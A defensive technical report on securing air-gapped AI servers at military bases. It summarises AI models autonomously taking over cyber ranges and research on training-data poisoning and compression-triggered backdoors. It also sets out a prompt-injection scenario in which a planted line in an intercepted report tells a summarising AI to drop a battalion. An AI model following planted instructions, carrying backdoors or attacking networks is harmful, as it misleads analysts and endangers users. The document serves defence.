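An attacker can exploit a login bypass with little more than access to the controller's network port. An air gap blocks that access from outside the base, but access from inside depends on how the soldiers who set up the shelter connected the cables. If the controller's port and the tablets share a network, one compromised tablet may be enough to reach the controller.

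### The UK test of December 2026

Until recently, taking over a whole network required skilled people and a lot of their time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much of this work AI models can do alone in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a weakly defended range with 32 steps. AISI reported that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

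On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

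Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar network may find a weakness that nobody has published, so the absence of published flaws is weaker evidence that a forward AI server is secure.

AISI's conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave the models extra access. The lack of defenders was probably the largest advantage, because fifteen hours of experiments leave many traces, and a competent security team would have had a fair chance of noticing them.

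Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model's ability to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three groups. These models still can't break some systems, but that set of systems is shrinking quickly and probably includes few forward servers that run fast-changing open-source software.

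### A base with few security staff

At $168 a run, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Any state could already afford to attack one important network, but now its few best hackers no longer limit how many it can target, so it doesn't have to choose. A battalion's server that was once too minor to justify a week of a specialist's time may now get the same attention as a headquarters.

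An enemy might not have access to OpenAI's models without their safeguards, but could use open-weight models instead. The Decoder reports that a long AISI test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy by about mid-2027. But AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

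Disconnected operation does help here. An AI model running in a distant data centre has to keep exchanging messages with the network it is attacking, for hours in AISI's test, so the attack stops if the base has no outside link. The attacker then needs to run an open-weight model on equipment nearby and find a way onto the local network, perhaps through a captured tablet within radio range. That is much harder than attacking over the internet, though a capable army could do it. Many forward AI servers will also be connected some of the time, and an intruder could get in then and leave a program behind.

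Most attacks will probably remain simple. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Over the summer, models from several AI companies also reached real systems by accident during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. This is fairly good news for a small base because the defences it needs are familiar, although it has less room for mistakes than before.

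CISA sent its own teams to break into two critical infrastructure organisations, and at both they gained control of the system that governs accounts across the network. One organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, but the other detected nothing (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Two cases are too few to establish a general rate, but detection may be harder at a forward base. Both organisations had a permanent place to work from, while a forward base may have only one or two administrators, who also run the radios and can't monitor the network around the clock.

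AI could do some of the monitoring, but defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon of the NCSC in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). One likely reason is that an attacker whose program crashes something can just try again, while a defender has to deal with every false alarm.

### Defences that work without a quick update

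The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advises technical teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. A server that is offline for weeks can't install fixes that quickly, so it has to rely more on limiting its exposure.

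Running fewer services is the easiest measure. A server that only answers typed questions doesn't need a video model, and one that doesn't need to share saved tokens with other machines doesn't need LMCache to accept outside connections. Removing unneeded features eliminates whole classes of flaw, including ones that nobody has found yet. However, a unit that suddenly needs to analyse footage can't do it until someone installs and checks the missing parts.

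The management controller should have its own network, with a cable that leads only to an administrator's machine. Someone with a stolen tablet then couldn't use a login bypass to get into it. This setup conflicts with remote management, which companies advertise as a strength of their containers and that a base without specialists may badly need. A reasonable compromise is to plug the controller into an outside connection only during planned maintenance.

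Mutual authentication blocks strangers on the base network. In ordinary web encryption, only the server proves its identity. With mutual authentication, the army also gives each tablet a secret key and a certificate, a signed file that ties the key to that device. When a tablet connects, it signs fresh data with its key, and the server checks the signature against the certificate. A small separate program should do this check before vLLM receives any part of the request, so that an attacker without a valid key can't reach the flaw in the video code. The worker processes inside the server can identify one another in the same way, which would keep attackers from reaching the copied flaw that Oligo found.

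Mutual authentication does little to stop someone from using a captured tablet, because the tablet's key still works. The base therefore needs its own list of cancelled devices that its administrators can change without asking headquarters. It also needs a reliable clock, or the server may treat every tablet's certificate as expired.

Some intruders will get in anyway, but least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires, limits what they can reach. The serving software needs to read the weights but not change them, and it has no reason to open connections to the internet or hold administrators' passwords. At NEAR AI, control of one server led to other systems, and the logs contained working keys. A forward AI server that holds no keys to headquarters would give the same intruder no way to reach other systems. Least privilege can't protect users' questions and the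 passages that go with them, because the serving software has to process them and whoever controls it can read them.

Monitoring has to work on the base, since an alert that goes only to headquarters is lost when the link is down. A forward AI server is easier to monitor than an office network because it does few things. Tablets send questions, the server sends answers, and an administrator occasionally signs in. If the serving software starts an unfamiliar program or tries to contact a new address, something is probably wrong. Activity logs should go to a second small machine so that an intruder who controls the server can't erase them.

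The base also has to decide in advance what an alert will trigger. Cutting the outside link is a good automatic response, since a remote attacker depends on the link, while the server can work without it. Stopping the serving software is more effective against a hostile program that is already inside, but a person on the base should probably make that decision, so at least one soldier on every shift has to know how to shut the software down.

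## Tampered models and hostile documents

A server can give bad answers even if the base has installed every fix, isolated the management controller and watched its logs. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Engineers can test an ordinary program one part at a time, but, as *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains, they have to judge a language model by its outputs. Those outputs can vary even when the question stays the same.

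An enemy can plant harmful examples in a developer's training data, alter the weights after training, or plant text in documents that the server will read. None of these attacks requires a flaw in the serving software, and an air gap doesn't stop them because soldiers carry the weights and documents across it. Someone who tampers with training data or weights usually wants to create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input (the trigger) sets off.

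### A few hundred documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of this text to tamper with a model. For a 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, which is more than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

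The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13B model's training data.

Few armies will train a model from scratch, but many will fine-tune one, so the team's fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. If this result carries over, the size of a collection like EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million records gives little protection against poisoning.

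However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex scheme for stealing data in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor survives the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a separate test on a 6.9B model, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The data for an army's own retraining is therefore the greater worry, because that retraining comes last and little clean training may follow it.

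### Clean data can strengthen a poison

When an army buys training records from several contractors, checking each delivery separately can fail, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German.

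The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy of the model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The original examples had been harmless on their own, but adding the clean lists produced a working backdoor.

Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to settle on the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the effect vanishes in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for L, the share of the hidden behaviour that the new model picks up:

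L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. The researchers chose these constants to show the shape of the curve, so the agreement with the measured 72% is not strong evidence.

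A contractor's repair records could act as the poison if they had a distinctive header that the other contractors' records lacked. Inspectors therefore need to test the model trained on the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest putting all the data in one standard format before mixing it, though they haven't tested this. Their language experiments used two small models and trained adapters in most cases. The models' small size is a good reason for caution about applying the results to a 70B model. The use of adapters is a weaker reason, because an army would probably specialise its model in the same way.

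### Weights that misbehave only after compression

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values were tenths, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore round to the same compressed model, and an attacker can look for one that behaves well until someone compresses it. Compression is then the trigger, or part of it. This matters for forward AI servers because many units will have no room for an uncompressed 70B model.

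Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrated this with GGUF, a family of formats that is popular for running models on local machines. They made three altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different hidden behaviour:

| Measure | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
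| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful buyer might have preferred it. After compression, its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point, which a tester running an ordinary quality check would attribute to rounding.

The danger grows when a model can operate other programs, because it may act before anyone reads its output. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, altered six such models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. At full precision, none of them carried out the attacker's action in tests. After compression in the format that best suited the attack, they did so in 76% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and task. Liu and Yan did not test models with 30 to 70 billion parameters.

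The compression method can affect whether an attack works. One method, GPTQ, which adjusts weights to make up for rounding errors in neighbouring weights, stopped Liu and Yan's attack in a small experiment. But an attack by Egashira and colleagues partly survived GPTQ, so armies shouldn't rely on it as a defence.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can break the attack, but Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount differed tenfold between two models. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) instead add a small correction that brings the compressed model's calculations closer to the original's. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, the correction reduced the share of harmful requests the compressed model obeyed from 91% to 3%. It takes only about 3.2% more memory, or roughly 1.1 GB for a 4-bit 70B model, but it's unclear whether the method works on models that large,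 because the largest in the main comparison had 3 billion parameters. Building the correction also requires the full-precision weights, so an army that accepts only a compressed file from its supplier can't use it.

### Saving memory and staying secure

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models on local hardware, calls this conflict between security and efficiency the "Security-Efficiency Paradox". Compression is one example, and pruning, in which engineers delete weights that seem unimportant, is another. The weights that make a model refuse harmful requests contribute little to everyday text, so pruning may remove them and leave the model as fluent as before. Retraining adapters on a base model can gradually wear away its earlier safety training. A stray memory error also does more damage in a compressed model, because flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight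 can halve its value or reverse its sign.

Most of the remedies in the survey reduce the savings from compression. Engineers can keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, buy error-correcting memory, and periodically reset the adapters.

The survey's own experiment only weakly supports the idea that compression harms safety by accident. Huang and colleagues gave ten harmful prompts to six small models at full precision and at 4 bits. After compression, two models refused one more prompt, one refused one fewer, and three did not change. One of the unchanged models was a 4-bit version in both runs. The evidence for deliberate tampering is much better.

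Running a 70B model at 16 bits would avoid backdoors that depend on compression, but it would also lose the memory savings. Eight bits is a poor compromise because Liu and Yan's attack worked there too. For most units, it makes sense to compress the model and test the compressed version thoroughly before it leaves the depot, which takes time before deployment but no extra memory in the field.

### What a signature proves

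To sign a file, a supplier computes a short fingerprint of it and locks the fingerprint with a secret key. The army recomputes the fingerprint and uses the supplier's public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one bit of the weights, the check fails. This protects well against someone who swaps the file on a portable drive, and armies can protect software updates the same way.

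A valid signature does not show how a model will behave. A supplier that has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will sign it in good faith, and the model will pass the army's signature check. In one of Liu and Yan's demonstrations, two servers loaded identical copies of a 9-billion-parameter model file, so the same signature would have been valid for both. The server running the model at 16 bits behaved normally, while the one running it at 4 bits carried out the attack every time.

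If the army stores a compressed copy of a model, the supplier's signature doesn't cover it, because the copy is a new file. Whoever compressed the model has to sign the new file and record which original it came from. This is often a third party. Egashira and colleagues describe outsiders compressing published models and uploading the results for others to use. An outsider's signature shows who compressed the model, not which company trained it.

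### What tests can find

Behavioural tests are good at measuring ordinary mistakes. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 1,000 test questions, its true failure rate on similar questions is probably below 0.3%. Tests can also confirm that a suspected trigger works. For compressed models, Liu and Yan recommend running the same questions at full precision and at every compression setting, and investigating any difference. This can still miss a backdoor that needs both compression and a trigger phrase, unless the questions include the phrase.

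An unknown trigger phrase is hard to find by trial. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take over 30 years. Automatic search has not solved this problem. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a test that ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates for every tampered model it examined. But when the search had to build a trigger from other starting points, it never found the real one.

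Inspectors who have the weights can also examine the model's internals. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of backdoors. Tampered models tend to repeat pieces of the data that created the backdoor, and part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search much smaller. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

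In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, without running the models. An attacker who knows the method can make it less effective.

A second model that the inspectors trust can help. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a trusted model to match a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Because the trusted model hadn't been trained on the trigger, it couldn't reproduce the hidden behaviour, and the two models also differed on prompts about related subjects. This worked on several kinds of backdoor, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so an inspector who didn't know where to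 look might do worse.

### An intercepted report

Text in a document can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. The server gives the model its standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. An attack that exploits this weakness is called prompt injection.

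Suppose soldiers intercept an enemy report about fuel deliveries to a northern and a southern battalion. The enemy expected the report to be intercepted and added a line telling any AI system that summarises it to leave out the northern battalion. A clerk adds the report to the document index. When an analyst asks where the enemy sent fuel this week, the server retrieves the report and two genuine ones that also mention the northern battalion. The model follows the planted line and describes only the southern battalion in its summary. The server keeps running, and the log records an ordinary question.

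| Control | Would it catch this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | No | Nobody has changed the weights |
| Backdoor scan | No | The model has no backdoor |
| Access labels | No | The analyst is allowed to read the report |
| Scan for odd characters | Only if the enemy used them to hide the line | Ordinary words look like the rest of the report |
| Standing order to ignore commands in documents | Sometimes | The model may follow the planted line anyway |
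| Program that compares unit names in the sources and the summary | Yes | The northern battalion is missing |
| Analyst who reads the originals | Probably | Three reports mention a battalion that the summary leaves out |

Filters deserve particular scepticism. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) gives results for several scanners on prompts with hidden triggers. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts that used look-alike characters, but the scanners caught almost none of the triggers made of ordinary words. Two of the scanners were built to detect prompt injection and might do better against an open command like the one in the fuel report, since a trigger word doesn't have to read like an order.

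Ordinary software can compare the unit names without a connection. This check would miss a planted line that changed a quantity or softened a judgement, so it can't replace the analyst. The base can also have the model summarise each captured document separately, which largely prevents one hostile document from distorting what the model reports from genuine ones. That danger is new. The enemy can still put lies in its own reports, but intelligence officers are used to that.

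Liu and Yan tested something close to this attack on a compressed 9B model in which they had planted a backdoor. When they put the trigger in text that the model received from another program, not in the user's request, the model carried out the attacker's action in 30 of 30 attempts. It never did so with clean text. The result suggests that an enemy could activate a backdoor behind an air gap by leaving the trigger in papers that the other side is likely to capture and scan. It doesn't indicate how often an untampered model would follow instructions in a hostile document.

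In another test, a tampered model copied a secret account detail into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts. A forward AI server that can send messages or change a shared map therefore needs a person to approve those actions. A server that only answers questions can mislead its users but cannot directly act on what it reads.

Once someone notices the fuel report, administrators have to remove it from the index and use the log to find every answer that drew on it.

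### How likely is serious harm?

Armies can plausibly keep these dangers small. A model from a known supplier with careful staff is harder to tamper with than an anonymous upload, and an army can ask the supplier for the full-precision weights and a record of the training data. The attacker also has to guess a lot in advance. Liu and Yan's backdoor, for example, depended on the name and format of a particular tool available to the victim's model. An enemy who poisons a public model can't be sure that the army will choose it, or that the backdoor will survive retraining.

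Limiting the server to a narrow task helps even more. If it only answers mechanics' questions from the manufacturer's manuals, the enemy has few ways to get a document into the index, and a mechanic will often notice when a repair doesn't work. The same model is much more exposed when it summarises captured papers, because the enemy wrote some of its input, so the two uses should have separate indexes.

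Human review is the least dependable of these protections. An analyst can catch a strange statement, but nothing in a summary shows that something was left out, and people use summaries when they have no time to read the originals. Review works better if the server displays the source passages beside the summary and the analyst has to open them before making an important decision.

Prompt injection is probably the most likely of these attacks on a forward AI server. The attacker only has to plant an instruction in a document that the other side will want to read, whereas poisoning a model takes skill, patience and some luck with the supply chain. A backdoor could do more damage, since one poisoned model might go to every unit that uses it. Most of the search for a backdoor has to happen before the server leaves the depot, because a base with one or two administrators has neither the full-precision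 weights nor the spare processors to do it later.

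## Patching a server that is offline

In the autumn of 2008, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) called agent.btz spread through the US military's networks on thumb drives. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, later wrote that it got in when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. It entered a network run by US Central Command and reached both classified and unclassified systems, according to Shachtman's *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010). CHDS, a homeland security centre at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports Lynn as saying that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Soldiers update an isolated server in much the same way, so they can infect it while patching it.

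The clean-up took nearly 14 months. Gen. Kevin Chilton, whose command helped to defend the networks, asked how many computers were on them and how each was configured, and still had no answer after more than a month. The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010 and made software updates and security training mandatory. It also sped up the introduction of software that monitors each machine for threats.

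Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some who fought the worm doubted this. The security company Symantec had rated the worm's family a very low risk in 2007, and Shachtman notes that the classified networks had only minimal connections to the internet, so a spy would have struggled to get anything out. Nobody established how much information leaked, if any. The doubts make the clean-up look worse, because the military took 14 months to remove a fairly crude program.

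Newer malware is better at getting information out. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a set of programs that the security company Zscaler found in December 2025 and linked to a North Korean group. One program uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and bring stolen files back, so each trip with the drive works like a slow network connection. Another infects new machines. Park names no victim network, and a decoy document suggests that the target was someone interested in North Korean media. The paper is therefore evidence of what the group can do, but not that it has broken into a military base.

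Park's programs run on Windows. So do all 17 families of air-gap malware that the security company ESET reviewed, according to SecurityWeek. Forward AI servers mostly run Linux, which gives them some protection. But the laptop that prepares the update drive may well run Windows, and an intruder on that laptop could replace files before anyone signs them.

### One fix, from disclosure to the base

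Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in serving software, such as the vLLM video flaw, and the army runs the affected version on an air-gapped server. The repair then goes through these steps:

1. The developers disclose the flaw, and the exposure window opens.
2. They release a corrected version, often on the same day.
3. The army's software team rebuilds its software container with the corrected version and everything that version needs.
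4. Automatic tools scan the new container for known flaws and hidden passwords.
5. An official approves it, or an existing approval covers it.
6. The team signs the container.
7. Staff move it from the unclassified network, where they built it, to the classified side.
8. A courier, convoy or satellite link takes it to the base.
9. An administrator there checks the signature.
10. The administrator starts the new version and asks it some questions with known answers.
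11. Users switch to the new version.
12. If something goes wrong, the administrator goes back to the old version, a step known as rollback.

Armies often transfer updates to the classified side through a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A simple kind has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, with nothing to send light back. This stops secrets from leaking out through the update channel, but the sender also gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact, so it has to include extra data for correcting errors or send the file more than once.

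The trial is harder at the base than in a data centre because there may be no second server. A 4-bit 70B model with ten users can need about 80 GB of memory, so the old and new versions may not fit on the graphics processors together. If they don't fit, the administrator has to stop the service for the trial, preferably at a quiet hour. Keeping the old version on disk takes little space and makes rollback possible without another convoy. Rollback also brings back the flaw that the patch fixed, so the base needs a plan for running the old version safely, for example with video turned off.

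Armies don't usually publish how long each step takes. The times below are assumptions that show how a repair could take either two months or less than a week:

| Stage | Slow repair | Fast repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and scan | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Approval and signing | 25 days | 0.5 days |
| Transfer to the classified side | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Carriage to the base | 21 days | 2.5 days |
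| Verification, trial and switch-over | 4 days | 1 day |
| Total | 60 days | 5 days |

Better programmers would make little difference to the slow repair. Most of its 60 days go on waiting for an official or a convoy.

### How long the files take to send

If the base has a satellite link, the transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the link. A 70B model at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 40 GB with its supporting files, or 320 billion bits. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), sending them takes 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days.

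Most updates can use an adapter instead of replacing the model. An adapter stores a correction to each of the model's large tables of numbers as the product of two much thinner tables. In Llama 3.3 70B, one common kind of table is 8,192 by 8,192, or 67 million numbers. An adapter with a width of 16 stores its correction to that table in 2 × 8,192 × 16 numbers, or about 262,000. Across all the main tables in the model's 80 layers, the adapter has 207 million numbers and takes up 0.41 GB at two bytes each.

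Engineers also build software containers in layers, so a patch to the serving software may change only the top layers. The container sizes below are rough assumptions.

| Delivery | Size | 1 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 70B model at 4 bits | 40 GB | 3.7 days | 8.9 hours | 53 minutes |
| Whole software container | 10 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Adapter | 0.41 GB | 55 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 33 seconds |
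| Changed layers of a container | 0.2 GB | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 16 seconds |

A security fix usually needs only the last row, so a slow link is not a good reason to leave a serious flaw unpatched. But a partial update works only if the base has exactly the version that headquarters thinks it has. If an administrator has changed something locally, the new layers may not fit, in which case someone has to send the whole container.

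These times also assume that the link never drops. Suppose it fails at random, on average every two hours, and the transfer has to start again each time. With T as the uninterrupted transfer time and m as the average time between failures, the expected total is:

m × (e^(T/m) − 1)

For the 40 GB model at 10 Mbit/s, T is 8.9 hours and m is 2 hours, which gives about a week, even if the link comes back immediately after every failure. Splitting the file into small pieces that the server checks separately brings the total back close to 8.9 hours, because each failure loses at most one piece. A long transmission also takes link capacity away from orders and reports, and if the base has to keep acknowledging what it receives, its signals may help an enemy find it.

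Delivering a whole model by truck is often faster than transmitting it. A truck carrying a 2 TB disk on a six-hour trip moves data at an average of about 740 Mbit/s. The delay comes from waiting for the next convoy.

### How many flaws are open at once

The average number of open flaws on a server is the number of new flaws per year times the average repair delay in years. With 12 serious flaws a year and a 60-day delay, the average is 12 × 60/365, or about two. With a five-day delay it falls to 0.16.

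If the flaws appear at random, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 1 − e^(−L), where L is the average number open at once. That chance is about 86% with the 60-day delay and 15% with the five-day delay. An enemy who gets onto the base network at a random moment will probably find a published flaw on the server with the 60-day delay.

Twelve a year is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a server that still has unneeded features. Four important vLLM flaws became public in 2026, and the operating system, the driver and the management controller have flaws too.

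Many bases will get updates in scheduled batches rather than one at a time. Suppose each fix takes 15 days to prepare and a convoy brings updates every 90 days. A finished fix waits between 0 and 90 days for the next convoy, or 45 days on average, so the average delay is 15 + 45 = 60 days. The average number of open flaws is again two, but the number rises to about 3.5 just before each delivery, which is when an enemy who knows the schedule would attack.

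The army can lower the average number of unpatched flaws by having fewer flaws as well as by repairing them faster. If turning off unused features cut the flaws that matter from 12 a year to four, the average at a 60-day delay would fall from two to 0.66. To match that through speed alone, the army would have to finish every repair within 20 days.

This calculation counts time from when a flaw becomes public, so it leaves out the time when only an attacker knows about it. It also treats every flaw as equally dangerous. A server with one unpatched flaw that any tablet can reach may be in more danger than a server with three that an attacker can exploit only with an administrator's password.

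### Proving that an update is genuine and current

A signature proves who approved a file, but not that the file is the newest one. An enemy who controls the delivery channel could keep sending last year's software, with its valid signature, to keep the base from getting a patch. If there is only one signing key, anyone who steals it can approve any file.

The Update Framework, an open design that academic researchers and developers of the Tor anonymity network first described in 2010, deals with both problems. It splits the work among four roles, each with its own key or keys:

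| Role | What its signature covers | Why it is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that count for every role | People can keep these keys offline and use them only to replace others |
| Targets | The approved files, with their sizes and fingerprints | Only these keys can approve new software |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | An attacker can't combine an old list with a new one |
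| Timestamp | A short statement of which snapshot is the latest | An automatic system can renew it often |

The server starts with a copy of the root list it already trusts. It checks the timestamp, then the snapshot, the list of files, and the file itself. If any check fails, it stops the update.

A role can also require several signatures, such as three from a group of five people. Suppose each person's key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. If the role needs only a single key, a thief has the same 5% chance of being able to approve hostile software. Requiring three of five keys lowers that chance to about 0.12%, as long as the thefts are independent. If all five people keep their keys in the same office, one burglary could give a thief enough keys to approve the software.

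Version numbers prevent forced rollback. The server stores the highest number it has accepted for each list and rejects any list with a lower one. The army can still withdraw a bad release by signing a new list, with a higher number, that points to the older program. But reinstalling a server from scratch erases the stored numbers, so the server might then accept an old list that hasn't expired.

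Expiry dates limit how long an enemy can hide a new fix. On an ordinary network, a timestamp might last a day or a week. If the enemy blocks newer timestamps, the server soon detects that its latest one has expired and warns the administrator.

This protection can block genuine patches at a forward base. If headquarters signs a timestamp that lasts seven days and the convoy takes 21 days to arrive, the server will reject the patch as stale. The army could make timestamps last 90 days, but an enemy who controlled the deliveries could then hide a new patch for up to 90 days.

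A better solution for a base with an occasional radio link is to send the large files by truck and the latest signed statements by radio. Two kilobytes of statements take about seven seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second, a speed that even long-range military radio can reach. A fully air-gapped server can't receive the statements directly, so a nearby headquarters could hold a timestamp key and issue fresh ones on a disc. An enemy who captured that key could make old software look current but couldn't approve new software.

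Expiry dates also depend on the clock. A typical quartz clock drifts by less than two seconds a day, which does no harm over a few months. But if the clock battery is dead, the clock can go back several years whenever the generator stops. The server may then treat expired statements as current, and it will reject certificates that seem to start in the future.

### When certificates and licences expire

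Under The Update Framework, expired metadata blocks new updates but leaves the old software running, whereas an expired certificate can stop the service itself. If the base uses certificates to identify tablets and one tablet's certificate expires on day 90 of a 120-day deployment, the server will reject that tablet for the last 30 days, even without an attack.

Companies with permanent staff and good connections make this mistake too, and they have more people than a forward base to find the cause of an outage. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of O2, a British phone company, for most of a day.

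Public web certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. An army that issues its own certificates doesn't have to follow these limits. It could make them last for the planned deployment plus a few months, in case the unit comes home late. But a captured tablet would then stay useful to the enemy for longer, unless the base revoked its certificate.

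Licences can fail in a similar way. Nvidia's software for sharing one graphics processor among several virtual machines needs a licence from a licence server and slows down without one. The army can run a licence server on the base, but someone has to renew the licences it holds. Open-source software such as vLLM has a modest advantage here because its licence doesn't expire.

A patch must also be compatible with the server's other software. Most AI programs reach the graphics processor through Nvidia's CUDA software, and CUDA 13 normally needs driver version 580 or later. A corrected vLLM that depends on CUDA 13 may therefore fail on a server that has been offline for a year. The new driver must also work with the server's kernel. On large servers that link their processors through Nvidia's switches, the program that manages the switches must be exactly the same version as the driver.

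Patching one program can require changes to three others and a restart. Armies can reduce this problem by testing and delivering the kernel, the driver and the serving software as one matched set. The depot needs to test each set on a server like the one at the base, since a set that works on newer processors may fail on older ones.

### Tools for offline delivery

Software often downloads missing parts during installation, which is impossible behind an air gap. Zarf, a free tool created by the American company Defense Unicorns, collects those parts in advance. An engineer lists what an application needs, and Zarf, running on a connected machine, downloads it all into one compressed package. The package also contains fingerprints of the files and a software bill of materials, which lists the software inside.

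On the isolated side, Zarf sets up a local store for software containers and redirects the application's requests to it, so the application doesn't try to contact the internet. Engineers can sign the package, split a large one across several drives, or leave out containers that an earlier package delivered. But Zarf packages whatever its user asks for, so if an intruder changed the software before the engineer built the package, Zarf would carry the change to the isolated side.

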